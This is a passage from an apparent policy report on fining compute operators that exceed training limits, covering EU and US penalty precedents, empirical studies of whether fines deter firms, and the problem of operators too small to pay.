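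EU judges rarely use their power to raise a fine, and the best-known increase, for the chemical company BASF in 2007, was about €54,000 on a fine of €35 million. Reductions can be much larger. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for rebates and payments that discouraged computer makers from using a rival's chips. In 2022 the General Court, which hears such cases first, found the Commission's analysis of the rebates inadequate. It still considered the payments unlawful, but it could not tell how much of the fine was for them, so it cancelled the whole fine. The Court of Justice confirmed the result in 2024. The Commission had meanwhile imposed a new fine of €376 million for the payments alone, which the General Court cut to about €237 million in December 2025.

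A regulator that fines an operator for an oversized run, a false report and poor security should set a separate amount for each breach, so that if one finding is overturned, the other amounts can stand.

EU law also bars punishing the same company twice for the same facts. Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million in 2011, and the competition authority fined it €37.4 million the next year over the same rebates. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that two authorities may both act if clear rules make this predictable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty matches the seriousness of the offense. An AI Act fine and a national compute penalty for the same run would have to meet those conditions.

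When two regulators punish the same conduct, the timing of their penalties can matter more than the amounts. In 2016 Italy fined Volkswagen €5 million over its rigged diesel cars. While Volkswagen was still appealing, it accepted a €1 billion German fine, which became final. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the Italian fine could not stand unless the conditions for double punishment were met. An operator facing two regulators in the EU therefore has a reason to settle quickly with the more lenient one. In the United States the bar on double punishment applies only to criminal penalties, so a company can owe both federal and state civil penalties for one failure to report.

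### Ten times the gain

Under the gain rule, a company that regulators would catch one time in ten should pay ten times its gain. No court appears to have ruled on a civil penalty that openly uses such a multiplier. The closest American cases concern punitive damages, which a jury awards to a victim on top of compensation.

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that a higher ratio of punitive damages to harm may be justified when an injury is hard to detect, and it repeated the point in 2008. This supports fining an operator a multiple of its gain, and some statutes already set penalties this way. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, in *Income-Dependent Punitive Damages*, cite an Alaska law that allows punitive damages of up to four times the profit when a defendant knowingly caused harm for financial gain. Defenders of the multiplier can also argue that an operator who knows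 the fine is ten times the gain can avoid it by applying for a higher limit.

The main precedent against raising a penalty to offset a low chance of detection is State Farm v. Campbell (2003). A Utah jury had awarded a couple $145 million in punitive damages against their insurer, on top of $1 million in compensation. Utah's highest court justified the award partly on the ground that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The US Supreme Court said that this had little to do with the harm to the couple, and that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. An operator would cite this ruling and argue that it is unfair to make one company pay for nine others that were not caught.

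The operator's comparison to State Farm is imperfect, because a jury picked the sum in that case, while courts defer heavily to penalties set by a legislature. The multiplier is also less unfair than it sounds, because it charges each violator for its own chance of escaping, and all ten accepted the same odds. The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Without a measured detection probability for hidden training runs, a regulator could not prove that the right multiplier was ten and not four, and a judge might reasonably hesitate to add $3 billion to a fine based on a guess.

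The multiplier is easier to defend when an operator conceals a run. If Operator A disguises a run as customer work, A itself has caused the low chance of detection. A heavier fine for the disguise punishes A's own conduct, and it should survive whichever way the Supreme Court decides Jouppi's case. A flat tenfold fine on every unreported run, including one that an operator forgot to report, would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

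In the EU, the cap on fines would usually limit the multiplier before the proportionality requirement did. Ten times Operator A's gain is $5 billion, more than three times the $1.5 billion maximum under Article 101. Within the cap, the Commission's guidelines for competition cases let it raise a fine above the company's unlawful gain, and in 2006 the Court of Justice accepted extra multipliers for very large companies. The guidelines don't include a factor for the chance of escaping detection. The Hungarian trucking case suggests that the Commission would have to justify such a factor for each company and each breach.

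European law more readily allows penalties that take the gain itself. Under Germany's general statute on regulatory fines, authorities are to set the fine above the offender's economic advantage, and they may exceed the statutory maximum to do so. Of Volkswagen's €1 billion fine, €995 million was the economic advantage and €5 million was punishment. Like disgorgement, a fine that takes little more than the gain deters only if detection is nearly certain.

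With better detection, a regulator could ask courts for smaller penalties. The multiplier is four at a detection probability of 25 percent, as in the Alaska statute, and two at 50 percent, which is the multiple US export law already applies to the value of a transaction.

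## Evidence on whether fines change what companies do

The caps and multipliers discussed so far are based on the assumption that a company compares its gain with the expected penalty and obeys if the penalty is larger. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on parents, paper mills and websites, but apparently never on data centers. Most of the violations they studied were also worth far less than the $500 million that Operators A and B each gain.

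### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known experiment found that a fine increased the behavior it was meant to deter. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for coming more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. In week 17 the six centers dropped the fine.

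| Average late pick-ups per center per week | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract set no penalty for lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The second is that parents had seen the teacher who stayed late as doing them a favor, which they should not abuse, but felt free to buy as much of the teacher's time as they liked once it had a price.

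A follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), recorded each family separately and found the same pattern. Lateness rose most among families that had already been late most often. In online surveys, by contrast, people who read about the same situation say that a fine would make them more punctual. These answers are weaker evidence than what parents did, but they are a reason not to expect every small fine to backfire.

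The explanation about manners probably has little bearing on a company with a compliance department, but the one about information applies better. An operator that doesn't know how a regulator would treat an oversized run may worry about losing its license. If the regulator's first response is a $1 million fine, the operator learns that the violation is cheap, and withdrawing the fine later would not restore its earlier caution. A regulator can limit this effect by making clear that it may suspend the license as well as impose the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have kept parents on time.

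### Paper mills that watched each other

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) provides evidence that fines work. It covers 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States between 1988 and 1996. Each mill had to report its water pollution every month, so the researchers could see violations whether or not an inspector had visited. The mills broke their limits 423 times in those years, and regulators imposed 24 fines for these violations, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000.

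In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 percent across all the mills in that state. The fined mill improved slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shimshack and Ward explain that managers don't know how likely the regulator is to punish a violation, so they raise their estimate when it fines a nearby mill and lower it when it leaves violations unpunished. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

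The drop was probably not just a run of violations ending on its own, because violations tended to cluster for about three months, while fines came more than five months after the violation on average. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills had begun hiding their pollution for fear of a fine. They compared reports made with and without an inspector present and found no sign of this, though they had no measurements taken without the mills' knowledge to test against.

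This result is surprising under the theory set out earlier. With one fine for every 18 violations, the expected penalty averaged about $2,700 per violation. That could deter a mill only if its gain from the violation was very small, or if managers also feared bad publicity and a hostile regulator. To have the same effect on a compute operator, those fears would have to weigh as much as a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars.

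The size of the fine seemed to matter much less than its existence. A fine 1 percent larger was associated with a 0.11 percent lower probability of a violation, which implies that doubling the fine would prevent about 7 percent of violations. The estimate is rough because it comes largely from comparing years with a fine to years without one, and it is a weak guide to the effect of very large fines. In a different industry, Shimshack and Ward cite a study of hazardous waste that found violations fell after the legal maximum rose, so higher caps can have some effect even before a regulator imposes larger fines.

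The effect on the mills also wore off. The estimated reduction in the second year was 27 percent and no longer statistically significant. A compute regulator with a handful of mostly compliant operators might go years without a case, and its reputation could fade in the meantime.

### Pooling the studies

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of measures against corporate crime. It sorted the measures into new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that effect varied between types of study. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

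The team's pooled studies of punishment showed no significant effect on companies. This doesn't prove that fines fail, because corporate crime ranges from price-fixing to late paperwork, and an average over such different cases can hide an effect that exists in some of them. The same team concedes in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that pooling studies of such a loosely defined subject is problematic.

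The underlying studies are also weak. The team's earlier review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), summarized 106 of them and rated the overall quality of the evidence as low. Older studies were more likely to find an effect, possibly because their designs were worse. The research organization 3ie, which assesses reviews of this kind, has low confidence in the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), by the criminologist John Braithwaite, is more favorable. It praises the team for finding so many useful studies but notes that most of the tests have limits.

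Schell‐Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, the plan for an update, attribute the poor evidence to the lack of a national database of corporate offenses in the United States and to research that consists mostly of case studies of sensational events. Among the questions they list as unanswered, the most important for compute operators is whether measures work differently on large and small firms.

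### Cookie banners

Data protection fines provide evidence about very large companies. European websites need users' consent to track them with cookies (small files stored on the user's device), and regulators hold that refusing must be as easy as accepting. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct the consent banners of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. The compliance rate, judged mainly by whether a banner had a "reject" button, rose from 2.94 percent in 2018 to 30.66 percent in 2024.

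Dimova and colleagues found higher compliance where regulators had been more active. The link may not be causal, because countries with active regulators may also have more careful website owners. The study's software also detected only about half of the banners that the researchers found by hand, and one of the researchers works for the CNIL, France's data protection authority. But the timing supports a real effect. In December 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Facebook's parent made similar changes outside France. Dimova and colleagues credit regulators' guidance as well as their enforcement, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the fines.

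The companies that sell ready-made consent banners to websites hardly reacted. Website owners, who have the duty to obtain consent, made most of the improvements. A compute law that binds only developers could similarly have little effect on the cloud companies that host them.

Bertrand du Marais, a commissioner at the CNIL, which imposed the fines, views them more favorably, as one would expect. He told Newman (2026), in *EU privacy rules spur platforms’ behavior changes on cookies, CNIL official says*, that large platforms had clearly changed their behavior. According to the CNIL's surveys, the share of users who manage or refuse cookies has roughly doubled since 2020, to about 40 percent. The CNIL's 2023 evaluation, *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies*, also credits its action plan with a substantial impact. The plan combined new rules, a period to adapt and then enforcement,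 so it is another mixed treatment, the kind that worked best in the 2016 review.

The effect of one fine is harder to detect when other things are changing at the same time. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examines website visits around the CNIL's first large fine on Google, €50 million in January 2019. The drop in visits was largest at about that time, but according to the paper it may have been the continuation of an existing decline.

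### The same companies, fined again

The CNIL has fined Google four times over consent to tracking and advertising. The last column of the table compares each fine with the sales of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the year before the fine (2018 for the first).

| Date | Fine | Conduct | Equivalent in Alphabet's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | €50 million | Unclear information and invalid consent for personalized ads | 4 hours |
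| December 2020 | €100 million | Advertising cookies without consent | 7 hours |
| December 2021 | €150 million | Refusing cookies harder than accepting them | 8 hours |
| September 2025 | €325 million | Cookies at account sign-up and ads among emails, without valid consent | 10 hours |

When the CNIL fined Google in 2020, it also gave the company three months to change its notices or pay at least €100,000 a day, according to ITPro's *Amazon and Google fined £122m for "insufficient" cookie consent*. Google usually corrected the specific practice the CNIL had punished, and the next fine was for a different one. Whether that counts as repeat offending depends on how broadly one defines the offense, but four fines in under seven years did not make Google careful about consent in general.

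A similar case in EU competition law involved much larger sums. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. In March 2025 it provisionally found, under the Digital Markets Act, that Google's search engine still favored its own services. Google disputes this. If the Commission is right, a fine of about 3 percent of a year's sales did not end the conduct. Google gains from better placement for as long as it lasts, so the total gain could easily exceed a one-time fine.

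These cases cannot show how often fined companies offend again. Regulators watch a company more closely after they have fined it, so they find more violations. Nobody knows how Google would have behaved if regulators had fined it ten times as much or not at all.

### Investors' reactions

Shareholders can lose more from a fine than the company pays. Across 25 announcements of GDPR fines, the fined company's shares fell by about 1 percent on average within three days, and the lost market value almost always far exceeded the fine. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1 percent fall is $5 billion, ten times the gain from the hidden run.

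But investors may have been reacting to the bad conduct that the fine revealed, or to the risk of losing customers. Averages also hide large differences between companies. *High-Profile GDPR Fines and Their Financial Impact on Listed Firms* (Pulcini, 2026) found that after fines above €1 million, some companies' shares suffered while others' held up. Regulators should not count on a fall in share price to make up for a low cap, and Operator B may have no listed shares.

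The possibility of a fine may change what companies do before any regulator imposes one. Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* describes research on companies subject to the GDPR. Together, they had about ten fewer data breaches a year after it took effect. When one had a breach, its shares fell by up to 5.3 percent relative to those of companies outside the law, which the researchers attribute to investors expecting fines and lawsuits. The GDPR also brought many new security duties, so the higher fines may not explain the improvement. Still, this is among the better evidence that liability encourages companies to protect data, and the theft of model weights is a similar problem.

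### Facebook's $5 billion

In July 2019 Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order, partly by letting outside apps collect data about users' friends. The penalty equaled about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and about 23 percent of its 2018 profit.

Facebook's shares rose nearly 6 percent in a day in April, when the company told investors to expect a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion and also reported strong sales. They rose another 1.8 percent on the day in July when the press reported that the FTC had approved the settlement. This second rise added about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the penalty. These gains don't show that the penalty cost nothing, because investors had feared something worse, such as limits on how Facebook could use data, and the settlement largely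 removed that fear. Facebook had lost more than $35 billion of market value in a single day in March 2018, when the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica broke.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement with Facebook. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that Facebook might still have profited from its violations. The FTC did not publish an estimate of Facebook's gain, so outsiders can't calculate the break-even probability. For Operator A, a fine of 9 percent of sales would be $4.5 billion, and the break-even probability would be 11 percent.

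The settlement also required Facebook to set up a privacy committee on its board, admit an outside assessor, and have Mark Zuckerberg certify compliance every quarter, with personal liability for false statements. Facebook's revenue grew 27 percent in 2019. The company later said it had spent $5.5 billion on its privacy program between 2019 and the start of 2023, more than the penalty. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the new order too, by misleading parents about a messaging app for children and by giving some developers data it should have cut off. Meta denied this and called the FTC's move a political stunt.

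The largest privacy penalty of its time was followed by a great deal of compliance work but, if the FTC is right, not full compliance. The new duties came with the penalty, so the case can't show what either would have achieved alone. The 2012 order, which carried no penalty, had evidently not been enough.

### Fines that nobody has paid yet

Facebook paid the FTC in the spring of 2020, within a year of the settlement, because it had agreed to the amount. Companies that contest a fine can take far longer. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) counts 833 GDPR fines for processing data without a proper legal basis as of March 2026, totaling about €3 billion, or €3.6 million each on average. Authorities have collected much less than they imposed.

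Ireland has the widest gap between fines imposed and fines collected because most American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Between 2020 and the beginning of 2026, its data protection authority imposed just over €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or half a percent. Under Irish law, a company that appeals doesn't have to pay until the courts have ruled. Most of the money is under appeal, including Meta's €1.2 billion fine, so the final collection rate will be higher, though nobody can yet tell by how much.

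The appeals can last for years:

- WhatsApp's owner contested a €225 million Irish fine from September 2021. In March 2025 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice was still considering whether the company could challenge the European board behind the decision.
- Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and the first court ruled in March 2025.
- Google's challenge to the €2.42 billion shopping fine ended in September 2024, more than seven years after the decision, and Google lost.

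France moves faster. Its highest administrative court upheld Google's €100 million cookie fine within 14 months.

A company that appeals an EU competition fine must either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. If it provides a guarantee, interest accrues on the fine at 1.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate. The Commission also imposes fines under Article 101 of the AI Act, so the same rules should apply to them. The table shows what delaying payment is worth for a $2 billion fine on an operator that gained $500 million and earns 10 percent a year on its money. The last two columns assume interest of 4 percent a year on the unpaid fine.

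| Years until payment | Value today, no interest | Break-even probability | Value today, with interest | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | 25% | $2 billion | 25% |
| 3 | $1.5 billion | 33% | $1.69 billion | 30% |
| 7 | $1.03 billion | 49% | $1.35 billion | 37% |
| 10 | $0.77 billion | 65% | $1.14 billion | 44% |

Interest makes up for less than half of the loss, because the rate is below what the company earns on its money. A law could close the gap by charging interest at the company's own rate of return, but that rate is hard to establish. A high fixed rate would be simpler, as long as the regulator repays the money on the same terms if the company wins.

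The guarantee may matter more than the interest, because Operator B could run out of money during a seven-year appeal, and the bank would then have to pay the fine.

Delay in paying a fine doesn't necessarily cancel its effect on other companies. The mills reacted to news of a fine within a year, and website owners added "reject" buttons while courts were still hearing appeals. But if managers learn that announced fines go unpaid, news of a fine should influence them less.

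### Inspections compared with larger fines

In Becker's theory, doubling the detection probability and doubling the fine deter a company equally if it is neutral about risk. The evidence suggests that their effects differ in practice, but studies disagree about which works better.

Among the paper mills, an additional fine reduced violations far more than an additional inspection did, and the effect of inspections almost disappeared after about a year. According to Shimshack and Ward, earlier research on pulp and steel mills had found that inspections improved compliance but had not measured fines separately. The 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues suggests instead that inspections and cooperation work better than punishment alone.

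The two results conflict less than they seem to. The mills already had about one inspection a year and reported their own pollution every month, with prison as a possible penalty for lying. The regulator knew about most violations but punished few of them, so the main gap was in punishment. Where regulators cannot see the violations, as with hidden training runs, a larger fine would do little, and inspection should come first.

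The few randomized experiments on inspections also give mixed results. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some high-risk workplaces for inspection, and injuries there fell by about 9 percent compared with similar workplaces it had not chosen. In the Indian state of Gujarat, regulators roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories, and pollution barely changed. The inspectors had already been visiting the worst polluters, and the extra random visits seldom found serious cases. In another experiment in Gujarat, the regulator assigned the factories' auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and double-checked some of their readings. Auditors became much less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and pollution fell.

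For compute, this suggests spending first on auditors whom the operator does not choose or pay, and on the independent meter readings discussed earlier. Extra visits add less if inspectors already know which sites to watch.

### From mills and websites to compute operators

The evidence applies best to duties that anyone can check. A missing safety framework is as visible as a missing "reject" button, so the chance of detection is close to 100 percent. Google and Meta changed their banners after fines worth only hours of sales, and a large compute operator would probably publish an overdue document under similar pressure. The evidence from paper mills suggests that fining one operator would also prompt others to publish theirs.

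None of these studies closely matches the case of a hidden run, where the gain is enormous and the operator can conceal the violation. The mills reported their own violations. Their main lesson, that fining one company makes others more cautious, probably still holds in an industry with five to ten frontier developers that follow each other closely, but the effect depends on the size of the fine. Suppose Operator A thinks it has a 5 percent chance of being fined for a hidden run, and a fine on a competitor raises its estimate to 15 percent. If the fine is $2 billion, the expected penalty rises from $100 million to $300 million, and A still gains by training. If the fine is $5 billion, the expected penalty rises from $250 million to $750 million, and A has a reason to stop. The first fine on a compute operator would show the others both how likely the regulator is to act and how large its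 fines are, so a small first fine could undo some of the deterrent effect of acting at all.

Some violations, as at Davis-Besse, don't begin with a company weighing the fine against the gain. If an operator misjudges its security or miscounts its computing operations, a higher fine helps only if it leads managers to check.

There are too few operators for researchers ever to make a comparison as large as the one across 217 mills. A regulator could still learn something by randomly choosing which sites its auditors visit each quarter and recording how often the operators' own reports match the meter readings before and after a fine. These results would take years to accumulate, so the first penalties will have to be set without them.

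## When a fine becomes a cost of doing business

A payment that a company owes the state can be a price or a sanction. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, defined a price as money people pay to do something the law permits, and a sanction as a loss they suffer for doing something it forbids. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, explains that prices suit activities whose best amount is above zero, while sanctions suit acts whose best amount is zero, such as violence, and have to be large enough to make people stop. Some pollution is worth accepting, for example, so a factory can pay for the damage and keep operating if its products are worth more than the damage. De Geest adds that lawmakers often mix the two up. Speeding tickets usually rise for repeat offenders, which makes no sense if the ticket is a price for the danger, since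 the fifth fast trip is no more dangerous than the first.

A charge for a late report that hides nothing can work as a price. A penalty for an oversized training run should be a sanction, because an operator with a good reason to exceed its limit can apply for a higher one. But a fine that the statute calls a penalty still works as a price if the run is worthwhile after paying it. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour. A penalty of $1 million a day adds about 42 cents to the cost of each chip-hour. The operator can treat that as a 21 percent rise in the price of computing and decide whether to continue the run on that basis.

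### Three tests

A legislature can apply the first test before it passes a law, by checking whether the expected penalty is smaller than the gain at a realistic detection probability, p. The hard part is choosing p. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that a third of the frauds committed by large listed companies ever come to light. Not every detected fraud ends in a fine, so p would be lower still. If p were a third for hidden training runs, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion to deter an operator that gains $500 million.

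This test can show that a particular cap is too low, but not how often companies profit from breaking the law. *Crime and the Corporation* (2022), by the law professor John Coffee, reports that cases in which the gain vastly exceeded the penalty are easy to find. Coffee concedes that there is no conclusive evidence, mainly because nobody knows how many violations go undetected.

The second test is whether a company's conduct changes after a fine. Braithwaite (2022), summarizing other scholars' essays, refers to financial corporations that average more than two offenses a week, and writes that deterrence is close to zero where detection is rare and the expected punishment is small. A regulator should look beyond the exact practice it punished. Google, for example, usually corrected that practice and was then fined for a different one. De Geest describes how people who profit from harmful acts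 avoid the obvious ones and choose versions that might have some social benefit. A chief executive who would go to prison for taking $10 million from the company may be able to collect the same sum through a complicated bonus formula. An operator fined for an unreported run could likewise split its next run into several "experiments", or describe part of it as producing synthetic data. The regulator would have to compare the operator's total use of computing before and after the fine to see whether it worked.

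The third test is whether the company plans for the cost or passes it on. Money set aside after an investigation begins is weak evidence, because accounting rules require companies to record a loss once it is probable and they can estimate it. A line for the fine in the project budget before the run starts is much stronger evidence. It would also show that the violation was willful, so a company with good legal advice is unlikely to put it in writing.

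Companies can pass on some fines more easily than others. An operator fined once for last year's conduct can't easily raise prices to recover the money, because its competitors did not pay the fine. A predictable daily charge is easier to recover. A cloud company could require a customer to reimburse any penalty that the customer's training job causes, and the customer would then consider the charge along with the rent. This does no harm if the penalty is large enough to deter the customer, but otherwise the cloud company loses its reason to check what the customer is doing. A compute law could make such clauses unenforceable for penalties on the operator's own failures, such as ignoring its meters.

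Insurance and tax relief can also reduce what a fine costs a company. US tax law generally does not let companies deduct fines from taxable profits. If it did, a $2 billion fine would cost a company that pays the 21 percent federal rate only $1.58 billion, and the break-even probability for a $500 million gain would rise from 25 to 32 percent.

### What a hidden run might be worth

The $500 million gain used so far is an assumption. No operator has published what it would gain from a run above its limit, but the gain has three main parts, each of which can be roughly estimated for Operator A.

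The largest part of A's gain is probably its lead over competitors. A sells $12.5 billion in a quarter. If releasing a better model three months early raises its sales by 5 percent over that period, and A keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar, the lead is worth $250 million. The second part is the use of hardware that would otherwise stand idle while the regulator considers an application for a higher limit. At $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips are worth $432 million over 90 days, but A could recover part of this by using them for other work while it waited. The third part is the money A saves by avoiding the review, such as the cost of outside auditors and the staff who answer their questions. Twenty people at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million a year.

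| Part of the gain | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from a three-month lead | $100 million (2% more sales) | $250 million (5%) | $1 billion (20%) |
| Idle hardware avoided | $108 million (a quarter idle) | $216 million (half) | $432 million (all) |
| Review costs saved | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $218 million | $476 million | $1.44 billion |

The middle estimate is close to $500 million. Even the high estimate could be too low, because customers who switch to a better model may stay. If the 5 percent increase in sales lasted two years, the lead alone would be worth $2 billion. But a competitor may release a better model the next week, and then the lead is worth almost nothing. The review costs are so small in comparison that an operator would be unlikely to break a limit to save them. It might well skip a required audit to save them, and a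 fine of a few tens of millions of dollars could be enough to prevent that.

Operator B has few sales to increase, so most of its gain comes from not leaving its hardware idle. If its $10 billion of equipment loses 20 percent of its value each year, 90 idle days cost it about $493 million. A young company with a new site and no license for large runs could therefore gain roughly as much from such a run as a company with 500 times its sales.

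### The caps compared

The table applies the main caps to the 90-day run, assuming that each rule covers both operators and that the regulator charges the full cap. The turnover rows include the European fixed sums where they exist. As before, the regulator can collect at most $1 billion from Operator B. "None" means that the fine is smaller than the gain, so no detection probability is high enough.

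| Cap | Owed by A | A's break-even probability | Collected from B | B's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation | $1 million | None | $1 million | None |
| NRC maximum, each day | $33.5 million | None | $33.5 million | None |
| $1 million a day | $90 million | None | $90 million | None |
| Twice the rental value of the run | $864 million | 58% | $864 million | 58% |
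| $10 million a day, after an order | $900 million | 56% | $900 million | 56% |
| 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 33% | $15 million | None |
| $20 million a day, after an order | $1.8 billion | 28% | $1 billion | 50% |
| 4% of turnover | $2 billion | 25% | $20 million | None |
| 7% of turnover | $3.5 billion | 14% | $35 million | None |
| 10% of turnover | $5 billion | 10% | $10 million | None |

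Operator A could treat any fine capped at $90 million or less as a small cost of doing business. The penalties of $10 million and $20 million a day apply only after an emergency order, so they don't penalize a run that the regulator has not yet found. The turnover caps could deter A, but only if regulators imposed most of the maximum fine. At 27 percent of the maximum, the share that Ireland charged Meta, a 7 percent cap produces a fine of $945 million and a break-even probability of 53 percent.

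For Operator B, the turnover caps deter less than a daily rate of $1 million. No fine in the table deters violations unless the regulator catches at least half of them.

Deterrence depends as much on the gain from a violation as on the penalty cap. The next table gives A's break-even probability for three gains, which are rounded from the estimates above.

| Cap | Gain of $200 million | Gain of $500 million | Gain of $1.5 billion |
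|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | None | None | None |
| $10 million a day, after an order | 22% | 56% | None |
| 3% of turnover | 13% | 33% | 100% |
| 4% of turnover | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 7% of turnover | 6% | 14% | 43% |
| 10% of turnover | 4% | 10% | 30% |

If the chance of detection is 25 percent, caps of 3 percent or more would deter Operator A from a run worth $200 million, but none of these caps would deter it from a run worth $1.5 billion. For Operator B, a $1.5 billion gain is more than the regulator could ever collect, so no fine would deter it even if detection were certain. Operators have the most reason to break the rules when a new model promises an unusually large lead, which may also be when the run is most dangerous.

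### Companies that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed what happens when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell also considered an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety.

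Suppose a safeguard costs Operator B $8 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It reduces the expected harm by $50 million, so it is worth buying for society. But B can lose only $1 billion, so the safeguard reduces B's own expected loss by only $5 million, and B saves money by going without it. Raising the fine would not change this, because B would already lose everything it has in a disaster.

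Shavell found that the problem is smaller when liability depends on fault. If B owes nothing after a disaster as long as it had the safeguard, buying the safeguard for $8 million removes B's entire $10 million expected loss. A compute regulator should therefore write down the precautions it requires and penalize operators for lacking them, preferably before anything goes wrong.

Operator A can pay far more, but no fine can make it pay more than it is worth. If its assets and expected profits were worth $200 billion, its shareholders would bear at most a fifth of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster. A fine imposed after such a disaster would also compete with the victims' claims for the same money.

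Companies can also make themselves harder to fine by borrowing. Admati and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies already in debt have strong incentives to borrow more, and that this can limit the fines they later pay. Suppose Operator B's lenders hold claims of $9 billion on its $10 billion of equipment, leaving $1 billion that the regulator can reach. If B borrows another $500 million against the equipment and pays it to shareholders, the regulator can reach only $500 million, and B's break-even probability rises from 50 to 100 percent.

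*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) examines the two remedies in its title. A regulator could apply the first by requiring every licensed operator to keep a minimum amount of assets, which lenders could claim only after the regulator. With $2 billion set aside, B's break-even probability would be 25 percent. However, the rule may keep out companies that would have run a site safely but can't raise the money.

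Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for more of the harm in advance through its premiums. This improves safety if insurers can see how careful the company is, but otherwise weakens its incentive to take care. An insurer could check whether a data center has locks, power meters and separate networks, but would find it much harder to judge whether staff follow the security rules. Insurance should cover victims' losses but not the penalty, because an operator insured against fines for its own hidden runs would have little reason to avoid such runs.

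### The deterrence trap and the equity fine

Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, gave the problem of the unpayable fine its best-known name, the deterrence trap. In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of punishment is 8 percent, the fine must be $12.5 million to offset the gain, which is more than the company has. No fine can deter this company if the chance is below 10 percent, which is its gain divided by its wealth. Coffee considered whether the company could borrow or pay in installments, but doubted that banks would lend much to a company that had just been convicted.

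Coffee thought the trap would be common because companies can hide many crimes. A price-fixing cartel needs several companies and many employees, any of whom may talk, and it has to deal with new competitors. A violation inside one company is easier to conceal, and a hidden training run is that kind of violation. He added that people who break safety rules can often persuade themselves that they are only exercising judgment, so they see little risk of punishment.

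In 1981 Coffee thought that few corporations, if any, could pay a $100 million fine. Amazon's cloud division had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $500 million a day. If Operator A is worth $200 billion, it falls into the deterrence trap only if the regulator would catch fewer than one run in 400. Operator B falls into it if the regulator would catch fewer than one in two. Among compute operators, the trap mainly affects young companies, specialist cloud companies with heavy debts, and companies that own a single site.

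Officials' reluctance to impose a ruinous fine usually limits the penalty for the largest operators. Coffee used the term "overspill problem" for the harm that a fine does to blameless people, such as workers and customers. *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, & Capital Structure* finds that at least 96 percent of US federal fines and penalties, by value, come from agencies that can reduce them for this reason. A cloud company that hosts systems for hospitals and banks would have a strong case for a reduction.

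His solution was the equity fine, which a company pays by issuing new shares to a public fund that can sell them. Suppose investors value Operator B at $8 billion because they expect large future profits, but a regulator could seize only $1 billion. B has 300 million shares and issues another 100 million to the fund. The fund then owns a quarter of the company, worth about $2 billion, and the original shareholders' stake falls from $8 billion to $6 billion. B keeps its cash to pay staff and serve customers. The $2 billion fine, which B could not have paid in cash, has a break-even probability of 25 percent.

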